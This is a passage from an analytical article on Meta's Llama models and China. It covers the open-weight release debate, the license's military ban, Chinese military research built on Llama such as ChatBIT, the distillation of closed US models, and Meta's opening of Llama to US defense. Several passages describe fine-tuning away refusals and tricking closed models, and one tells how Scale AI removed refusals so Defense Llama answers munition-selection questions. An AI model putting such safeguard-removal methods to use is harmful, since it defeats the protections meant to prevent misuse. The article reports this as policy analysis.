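# Meta's Llama and China: use by Chinese military researchers, access for US defense, and the effect of DeepSeek

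## The cases for and against releasing Llama, given competition with China

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company Meta. Meta released the first models in February 2023, and since July of that year almost anyone has been able to download, change and run Llama for free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that releasing Llama this way helps the United States compete with China. His critics think it gives American technology to China, including its armed forces, for nothing.

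In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Three days later, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released downloadable models that rivaled the best American ones. Supporters and critics of releasing Llama had made their arguments before these events, and most of those arguments concern the consequences of publishing a model's weights.

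### Weights, and why a release is permanent

A language model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access through websites and programming interfaces. Developers of closed models like these can monitor what customers do and bar those who misbehave, as Billy Perrigo explained in TIME in July 2024. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor or bar users in this way.

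NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes what changes when a developer publishes a model. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task, which takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. The developer cannot take the model back, because even if a website deletes the file, people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

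Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a user who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then share the altered copy. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, since users trick the models into giving forbidden answers and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Overall, though, NTIA found far fewer safeguards of this kind on open-weight models.

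Another way to benefit from someone else's model is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Distillation requires only the outputs, so a closed model can be distilled too if its developer doesn't notice.

### From a leaked research model to Llama 3.1

Meta released the first Llama models cautiously, under a noncommercial license. *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023) announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case to "prevent misuse".

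The arrangement lasted a week before someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly put copies on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face while Meta filed takedown requests. Meta did not deny the leak and, in a statement quoted in VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position. He said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was still fairly closed to the public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out."

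Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on July 18 and made its weights free for commercial as well as research use. The company said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, which had been restricted to research. It also argued that releasing the models openly would make them safer, because thousands of outside developers could test them, find faults and help fix them.

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described it as comparable to the leading closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then, people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times. Meta had trained the largest version on over 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. US export rules barred the sale of those chips to China but did not restrict the finished weights.

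The new release also loosened the terms on distillation. Llama 2 and Llama 3 users could not train other models on Llama's outputs. From Llama 3.1 on they could, as long as any such model they distributed had a name beginning with "Llama". Meta wanted people to do this, and VentureBeat reported that it was presenting the 405-billion-parameter version as a teacher for smaller models.

### What the license forbids

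Meta has never allowed military use under its standard terms, but the form of the ban has changed. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, the 2023 research license, put the ban in the body of the contract. Users could not use the software, anything they derived from it, or the data it produced for "military purposes". The same clause banned uses involving nuclear technology, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance.

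With Llama 2, Meta moved the ban into a separate acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" as activities that risk death or bodily harm. It drops the blanket ban on surveillance, though users still may not process sensitive personal data without the consents required by law. Meta kept the military wording for Llama 3.1 and in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* in 2025. ChatBIT's makers used a 13-billion-parameter model, a size available in both of the first two Llama generations, and the terms for both prohibited what they did with it.

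Another clause in the Llama 3.1 license, which Hugging Face displays on the model's download page, requires a company to ask Meta for a license if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Meta may refuse for any reason. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, identified companies that the same clause in Llama 2 would affect. Snapchat and WeChat, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, were above the threshold, and TikTok, from China's ByteDance, was forecast to be above it too. The clause can therefore shut out some of China's largest technology companies, but only because of their size. Chinese startups and universities are below the threshold, and the license grants its rights "worldwide".

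Meta has few ways to enforce these terms. If a user breaks them, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations. It needs these reports because, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it cannot view what people put into or get out of a model they have downloaded. On the same page, Meta invites researchers and government agencies whose plans the policy forbids to ask for an exception. Meta can therefore waive the military ban, as it did for the United States in November 2024.

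These restrictions are also why many people object when Meta calls Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, says an open source license may not discriminate against persons, groups, or fields of endeavor. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it found that the Llama 2 license discriminates against some users through the user threshold and against some uses through the acceptable use policy. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also objects that Meta does not disclose its training data. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other recent releases of comparable models. In its FAQ, Meta now answers the question of whether Llama is open source by describing a "bespoke commercial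 license".

Meta can call a PLA institute's use of Llama unauthorized only because Llama's license does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A license that met the definition could not exclude military users, so the institute would have been free to use the model.

### Zuckerberg's argument

On the day Llama 3.1 came out, Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Much of it concerned developers and Meta's own business, but one passage took up the objection that open release would give China the best American models. The reasoning runs like this:

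1. China is good at espionage, and most technology companies could not stop it from stealing their weights.
2. So closing American models would not keep them from China.
3. It would keep them from startups, universities and small businesses, to the disadvantage of the United States and its allies.
4. It would also make it more likely that the United States does not lead in AI at all.

The claim about theft is plausible because a model's weights are just a file. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* quotes Zuckerberg as writing that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy." Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, attacked the conclusion Zuckerberg drew from this. Miotti told TIME that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors can steal the technology, and yet "his solution is to just give it to them for free."

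Miotti has a point, because the weakest step in Zuckerberg's argument is from "China can steal weights" to "closing models will not work." A thief has to target a particular company, which can make theft harder, and may not share the stolen weights. A public download is available to every laboratory, police bureau and military college in the country on the first day. Zuckerberg may be right that closing models would make little difference to China's best-funded state programs, but it could make a large difference to the hundreds of ordinary institutes that no spy agency would bother to supply. The leak of the first LLaMA doesn't settle the matter in his favor, because Meta had already sent those weights to outside researchers, which is much riskier than keeping them in-house.

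Everyone else does lose something, but less than the letter suggests. A startup or a university can still pay to use a closed model, but it loses the freedom to alter the model and to run it without sending data to another company. NTIA counts both freedoms among the main benefits of open weights, especially in fields such as medicine and finance.

The claim about American leadership is harder to judge because it depends on what other countries would use if they couldn't download American models. NTIA gave it some support, reasoning that foreign governments and companies with access to good American open models would have less reason to build their own or adopt China's. Meta later developed this into the argument that some open model will become the world's standard and that it should be an American one.

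Zuckerberg also wrote, about misuse in general, that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. That may hold for criminals, but it does not address a bad actor that is itself a large government. Zuckerberg has since grown more guarded about release in general. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he now thought the risks of superintelligence might require Meta to be selective about what it open-sources.

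### The critics' argument

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, made this objection in TIME the day after the letter appeared. He said that "the most authoritarian states will likely repurpose models like Llama" to hold on to power and commit injustices. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, added that AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation would do the most harm in poorer countries with young institutions.

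The US government had raised a related concern nine months earlier, in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order said that publishing weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation, but also "substantial security risks, such as the removal of ..." It told the Commerce Department to study the question, which led to the NTIA report, but did not restrict open release. The order is no longer in force.

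That report makes the fullest case against release. A rival military could try American models on target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms, among other uses. It could run them cheaply on its own computers, even in places with poor network connections, and the American developer would never know. Its engineers could study how the models work and build better ones. All this would undercut US controls on chip exports, which aim to slow China's military AI by making it hard to train strong models. China would not need to train a strong model if it could download one.

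Where the PLA is concerned, Meta's inability to enforce its license is probably a more serious problem than the loss of safeguards. Refusals matter when someone wants help with a weapon or a computer virus. But much military work consists of summarizing reports and answering questions about doctrine, which even a model with its safeguards intact would be unlikely to refuse. ByteDance has business abroad to protect and may well respect Meta's terms, but a Chinese military institute has no reason to fear a court in San Francisco. It can keep using its copy even after Meta terminates the agreement.

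Developers can stop misuse of closed models more easily, though not completely. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers with ties to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model ran on its own servers. But those hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available, so closing a model does not deter such people from using it.

In mid-2024, the critics lacked evidence of how much difference open weights made. NTIA (2024) examined marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. It concluded that, for military research in rival countries, this risk was "unknown". It therefore advised the government to monitor for risks but not restrict the release of current models.

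### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is over three questions of fact. One is whether Llama has helped China's military. Authoritarian states could repurpose the models, as Chaudhry predicted, without gaining much from them, and a PLA project built on Llama is weak evidence that Llama helped if a Chinese model would have worked as well.

Another question is whether Meta can control who uses Llama for defense through its terms. The terms forbid anyone to use Llama for military purposes, but Meta can grant exceptions to governments it favors. If the ban stops only those willing to obey it, then before November 2024 it mainly held back the American military and its allies.

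The last question is whether open release keeps American models in the lead. Zuckerberg's case depends more on this than on the point about espionage. If releasing Llama leads the world to build on American technology, that could justify giving a rival some help. But if Chinese companies take what they can from American models and then release better ones, the United States will have helped a rival without getting the lead that was supposed to justify it.

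## What Chinese military researchers did with Llama, and how much it helped them

In mid-2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built to answer questions about military affairs, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Open-source intelligence is intelligence from public material such as news reports and websites, and is unrelated to open-source software. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records that they had collected online. They wanted a specialized model because existing ones made things up too often for analysts to rely on them.

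Two of the six worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The other four, including the lead author, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They acknowledged a grant from Beijing's municipal natural science foundation, a civilian body, though the journal belongs to a PLA university.

Two articles brought ChatBIT to English-speaking readers on November 1, 2024. Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Cheung (2024) also covered several other Chinese papers on Llama.

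### How the team adapted the model

According to Cheung, the team used low-rank adaptation, which takes less computing power than full fine-tuning, where all of a model's weights are adjusted. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each matrix unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices beside it. Multiplying the thin matrices together gives a matrix the same size as the original, which the model adds to the original. The "rank" is the width of the thin matrices.

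As an illustration, take a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a size that occurs throughout the 13-billion-parameter model, and suppose the rank is 8:

- Full fine-tuning trains 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 numbers, or about 26.2 million.
- Low-rank adaptation trains one matrix of 5,120 × 8 and another of 8 × 5,120, which makes 81,920 numbers.

That is about 0.3 percent of the original number. The lower memory and computing requirements make this kind of work feasible for an ordinary university laboratory.

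### What the test measured

The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot. Academics, mostly in the United States, had made Vicuna-13B in 2023 by fine-tuning a Llama model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Zhang and colleagues reported that ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on the BLEU measure, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. They concluded that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information on military subjects.

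These scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a prepared reference answer. BLEU, devised for machine translation, counts the words and short phrases in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and penalizes answers that are too short. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

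None of them checks whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometers." The answer "The missile has a range of 900 kilometers" is badly wrong but matches seven of the eight words, while "It can hit targets 300 km away" is correct but matches only the number. A lead of two or three points on a scale of 100 could therefore mean that ChatBIT's answers were more accurate than Vicuna's, or only that fine-tuning had made their wording closer to the references. The second explanation is especially plausible if the references came from the same collection as the training dialogues.

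Vicuna was also easy to beat. It was a general-purpose chatbot, more than a year old when the paper came out, and no one had trained it for Chinese military questions. Comparing the team's model with a Chinese open-weight model given the same fine-tuning would have shown whether starting from Llama gave the team any advantage.

Cheung describes two sample questions from the paper. The first was about the US Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account of the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The second was about "combat power contribution rate" and its relation to combat effectiveness, both measures for evaluating weapons systems. ChatBIT analyzed it in depth and Vicuna answered superficially. But the developers picked these examples, and a search engine could have answered the first question.

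The 90 percent figure that Tom's Hardware gave for ChatBIT was a developer's rough estimate for a different chatbot, Vicuna. The headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* said that ChatBIT allegedly performed at around 90 percent of the level of an OpenAI model. Reuters had reported that ChatBIT outperformed other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung attributes the figure to Vicuna, citing its developers' March 2023 announcement. They had used GPT-4 to judge the answers and claimed that Vicuna reached about 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT at the time, so the figure wasn't a comparison with GPT-4.

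### Which Llama, and when

The reports also disagree about which Llama model the team used, but it was almost certainly the first Llama. In the version of the Reuters story on the South African site Daily Maverick, James Pomfret and Jessie Pang wrote that it was the "Llama 2 13B" model that Meta had released in February 2023, but Meta did not release Llama 2 until July of that year. A shorter copy of the Reuters story has "Llama 13B" instead. Cheung writes that the model was based on Llama 2, but says it was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and cites Meta's paper of February 2023. Both details fit the first generation, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The original Vicuna was also a version of the first Llama, and Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B", with the capital letters that Meta used only for the first generation.

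The first Llama was a restricted research release that leaked, and nobody has reported how ChatBIT's makers got their copy. However they got it, they could have built ChatBIT even if Meta had stopped at that limited release, so the project is not much evidence for or against Meta's later decision to let nearly everyone download Llama.

The paper probably came out in June 2024, as Reuters says, though Cheung dates it to March. It appeared in that year's third issue of a journal published every two months, and the March date may come from reading the issue number as a month.

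### Jamming, war games and policing

Several other Chinese groups did use Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, tried it in simulated air combat in which an aircraft defends itself by jamming enemy radar. As Cheung explains, Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and smaller programs, trained by trial and error, made rapid adjustments as the enemy maneuvered. The combination raised the reward score by roughly 25 to 31 percent.

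The reward is the score that the simulation gives for successful jamming, under rules the researchers write themselves. An increase of that size shows that the language model helped in the simulated fight, but it doesn't show how well the system would work against a real radar, whose operators also adapt. Still, the AVIC paper is better evidence for the critics of open release than ChatBIT is, because it concerns a combat task, Meta released the model intentionally, and the researchers measured an effect on the task itself.

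Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer under US sanctions, worked with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on "computer-generated forces", the simulated units that soldiers train against in war games. They wanted the model to make decisions for these units and write varied scripts for their behavior, so that the units would react to terrain and enemy movements more like real troops. Cheung thinks this could improve PLA training, but gives no test results.

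Chinese police researchers proposed using Llama for more ordinary work. It could extract information from reports, summarize incidents and classify events, which would give officers more time for emergencies. Cheung adds that a Llama-based system could draw on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to predict where police should go. He says such techniques were being studied in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province. Police use of Llama is disturbing in an authoritarian state even if the software only sorts paperwork, but these papers show little sign of a finished system.

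### The argument over ChatBIT

Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the system's developers did not say whether it had entered service. They wrote that they would later explore uses in "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making". China's defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to questions.

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching" how to use open-weight models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. In his article, he called Meta's license restrictions "paper tigers". He was right, and Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, could only call any PLA use of its models "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung also wrote that these adaptations were improving China's defense capabilities, but the papers he describes are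 experiments and proposals, and he names no Llama-based system that a PLA unit was using.

Meta's main defense, a spokesperson told Reuters, was that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The first Llama, which ChatBIT used, was outdated, since it was 20 months old and Meta had released several better generations. But AVIC and NORINCO had both used Llama 2, so "single" was accurate only for ChatBIT.

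Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that developers use to train most models, and she doubted that the team had achieved much. Her comparison is misleading. ChatBIT's makers needed only 100,000 records because Meta had already paid to train the model on a trillion tokens. Critics of open release worry about exactly this benefit. Pineau's doubt about the result is more convincing, since a set of dialogues this small can teach a model a style and a specialized vocabulary, but probably not much new military knowledge.

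Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also saw ChatBIT as just a simple question-answering bot. His colleague William Hannas told Reuters he didn't see how the United States could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists worked together too closely. A CSET paper had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. Hannas may well be right that nobody can keep American ideas out of China, but that doesn't show that withholding model weights would be pointless, because finished weights are much more useful to a small military institute than a paper explaining how to build a model.

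In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015 onward. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and full of false claims, and said it did not operate its services in China. Wynn-Williams had left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama, so she could speak from experience about the briefings but not the model. The ChatBIT paper doesn't support the link she drew. The work required Llama's weights and some public data, and nothing in the paper points to help from Meta.

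### The PLA turns to Chinese models

In 2025 it became easier to judge whether Llama gave Chinese military researchers something they could not have found elsewhere. The security company Recorded Future reviewed Chinese patent filings, procurement records and company statements. Its report, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), found that the PLA and China's arms industry were very likely building intelligence tools on a mix of foreign and Chinese models.

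Geng Guotong, one of the two PLA researchers behind ChatBIT, is also the first inventor on a patent application that his center at the Academy of Military Science filed in December 2024. It describes a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs for intelligence analysts. The application mentions Llama, BLOOM, which came from an international research project, and the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. At least for this task, the center seems to have regarded Llama as one of several models it could build on.

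Others made similar choices. In October 2024, NORINCO's research academy applied for a patent on a military model, based on ChatGLM, that would help at every stage of intelligence work. DataExa, a contractor that sells to the PLA, had Llama on the platform it used to develop its "Tianji" military model, but a November 2023 video of the finished product showed its intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology was still interested in Llama. Its October 2024 patent application on processing satellite images repeatedly refers to small versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama, Meta's model for programming.

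DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and arms industry procurement records, far more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. The earliest was from February, and some came from the same documents. TRS, a Chinese company that had built its line of models on DeepSeek, said in its annual report that it had supplied a model for open-source intelligence to defense customers, including two PLA universities. ChatBIT was meant for much the same work. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate, and that it remains unclear how far the PLA will use them.

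In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one named Qwen. NORINCO had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, or establish that all the products existed. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another PLA request, for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

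In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Jamestown researchers Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek. They point out that this is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Experts at one PLA academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, and found that V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes suggested overly aggressive choices of target. Police forces had several pilot projects but mostly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

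The public evidence on Llama consists mainly of papers and patent applications, while the evidence on DeepSeek includes tenders and contracts. Researchers publish papers about all sorts of models they happen to have, but a tender means that part of the military wants to spend money on a product. Some PLA authors also explicitly value DeepSeek because it is Chinese and runs on Chinese chips. They call this "algorithmic sovereignty", which Llama could not offer however good it was.

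Llama probably helped Chinese military researchers most in 2023 and 2024, when good Chinese open-weight models were fewer and weaker. It let them learn how to adapt a language model to military work, and some of that experience will have carried over to the models they use now. The benefit is real but looks modest. But the PLA does not publish its most sensitive work, so it might have used Llama in ways that never appeared in a journal.

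### Training on the outputs of closed models

Closing Llama would not have stopped Chinese military researchers from benefiting from American models, because they were also distilling closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported this at the end of July in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), after reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, over 60 of which Cheung had analyzed.

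One of the papers came from PLA Unit 96941, which Reuters describes as a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, though Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA's missile force. Its researchers wanted a model to summarize the source code of military software, but considered outside companies' services unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes their finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

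Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT. They generated eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the results. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations of its policies.

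These cases weaken the argument that Meta could have kept China's military from benefiting from American AI by keeping Llama closed, because military-linked researchers also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had kept their weights private. Cheung considers distillation of Western models important to Chinese AI, but "not decisive". He also notes that Chinese journals publish research one to two years after it is done, so these papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024.

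Distillation still helps researchers less than downloading a model does. They have to keep getting access to the American service, which can detect them and cut them off, and they get only the answers they ask for. They also need another model to train. Unit 96941 used a Chinese one, and by 2025 anyone in the PLA who wanted a strong open-weight model to run on their own computers could get one from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

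## Meta opens Llama to the US military and its contractors

On November 4, 2024, three days after the first reports about ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring the models to government: the defense contractors Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Anduril; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM; the data and AI companies Palantir, Scale AI, Databricks and Snowflake; and the consultancies Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte.

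Clegg described what a few of them were doing. Oracle was building on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams with tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Of the projects described here, this was the only one close to combat. Lockheed Martin had already added Llama to its "AI Factory" to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Lockheed Martin (2024) added that its engineers had built Llama into a tool that processes large quantities of data on premises.

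### An exception outside the published terms

Llama's acceptable use policy banned military use, which Clegg did not mention. Meta was making an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. A Meta spokesperson said similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access. These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

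Meta did not change the text of its policy. In August 2026, its website still had the Llama 3 version, which bans military uses and espionage. The Llama 4 policy, which Meta issued months after Clegg's post, repeats the ban and makes no exception for any government. Meta permits military use through separate arrangements with the users it approves, and it decides requests for exceptions case by case.

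Zena Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, wrote that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. "Contravene" may be too strong, since a company can waive its own terms. But from November 4, the ban openly depended on who the user was, even though the policy lists military uses among activities that risk death or bodily harm, and that risk is no smaller when the user is American.

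Meta could reasonably defend this, since governments sell arms to allies and refuse them to rivals, and few people call that hypocrisy. Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security must do so ethically and lawfully, and he cited a declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had joined. But Meta could not hold them to this. Bloomberg reported that the company would have no say in how agencies or its partners used Llama.

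### What ChatBIT had to do with it

Meta was promoting Llama to the US government before Reuters published its story about ChatBIT. In Meta's (2024) transcript of an October 30 earnings call, Zuckerberg says the company is "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government." This isn't conclusive, because he did not mention defense, and Meta, which commented for the Reuters story, might already have known it was coming.

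Scale AI's timetable is better evidence. On the day of Clegg's post, the company demonstrated Defense Llama, a military version of Llama 3. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale had developed it "over the last year", and officials were already trying it on classified systems. Llama 3 had come out only that April, so Scale had worked on that model for less than seven months, but it could hardly have done all the work in three days. Meyer also thought the announcement was unlikely to be a reaction to ChatBIT, because Meta could not have assembled so many partnerships that quickly.

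This timetable means that either Meta had privately given permission to Scale, a company it had invested in, or Scale had gone ahead without permission. Either way, the published ban had not kept Llama away from the US military before November 2024.

ChatBIT may still have affected when or how Meta made its announcement. Two people with knowledge of the company told the New York Times, in a report republished by the Deccan Herald, that Meta's executives feared governments would regulate open-source AI harshly. The Times added that the Reuters story had heightened those fears. The fears had some basis, since Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the story by calling for export controls to "keep American AI out of China's hands", as Meyer noted.

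But Meta had other reasons to act that autumn. In October, the White House had directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI more urgently, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department on the same day as Meta. Clegg's post doesn't mention ChatBIT. Apart from the Times's account of the executives' fears, the only sign of a link between ChatBIT and Meta's decision is the order of events.

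### Why a military might want open weights

Clegg presented military access as part of a race with China to set the world's standard for open models. The practical case for military access is narrower and stronger. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several benefits.

The Pentagon can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so secret data never goes to the developer, and it may not have to certify that developer as a supplier. Engineers who have the weights can also retrain the model on government data, which military work may require as conditions change, and look for the cause when its answers get worse.

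The third is independence from any single supplier. If the Pentagon builds a system on a closed model, it depends on the developer for every change to the model. With open weights, it can invite other companies to compete for the maintenance. CSIS compares this to aircraft maintenance, which outside companies struggle to do without the technical data. The US Army cared enough about the problem to turn down a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower than the winner's, because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open design.

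CSIS called its evidence preliminary and urged the Pentagon to collect data on where it used open models and what they saved. The security benefit has shrunk more than the other two, because developers of closed models now have agreements to run them on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Even so, this argument supports giving the weights to the military, which Meta could have done without giving them to everyone else. Public release has further benefits, because outside developers find flaws and make models cheaper to run, and many contractors learn to work with them. Whether those benefits justify letting the PLA download the same weights is a separate question, and CSIS left open whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

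### Defense Llama and the airstrike advertisement

Scale AI built Defense Llama partly because safeguards in commercial models led them to refuse some military questions. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that an officer planning an exercise would slam the laptop shut if the model replied, "You should seek a diplomatic solution."

Scale removed many of the refusals by fine-tuning the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. To get the right tone, its staff showed the model examples of the responses they preferred, many based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. The Llama 3 policy did not forbid users from removing safeguards, but the Llama 4 policy does. A contractor that wanted to do the same with Llama 4 would need Meta to waive that clause as well as the military ban.

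Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model the same questions. When asked which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility, Defense Llama gave a long answer that mentioned the target's hardness, the distance to civilians and the time available, while the other model declined to answer. The comparison showed that Defense Llama would answer such questions, but not whether its answers were good.

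Later that month, The Intercept (2024) showed munitions experts a similar example from Scale's website. In the advertisement, a user asks which JDAMs (bombs fitted with a kit that makes them guided) an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. Defense Llama's response lists three options, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

The experts thought both the question and the answer were bad. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said it would be "worthless" for a chatbot to give such advice knowing only that the building was concrete. He also found technical errors and noted that the US arsenal has no 500-pound penetrating bomb. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting unit was using a model like this to choose weapons, and that anyone who proposed it would be laughed at. N.R. Jenzen-Jones,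 director of Armament Research Services, worried more about less expert users, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes.

Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the image was only meant to show that a model customized for defense could answer military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example from a website as the output of a deployed model. Scale then added a caption, "for demo purposes only", but did not answer when The Intercept asked whether the Defense Department was using the tool as shown. Meta declined to comment.

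Horniak has a point, since the experts were judging an advertisement. But Scale chose the example to promote a product it described as accurate, and training on military documents should prevent the kind of errors Ball found.

### Allies, civilian agencies and Anduril

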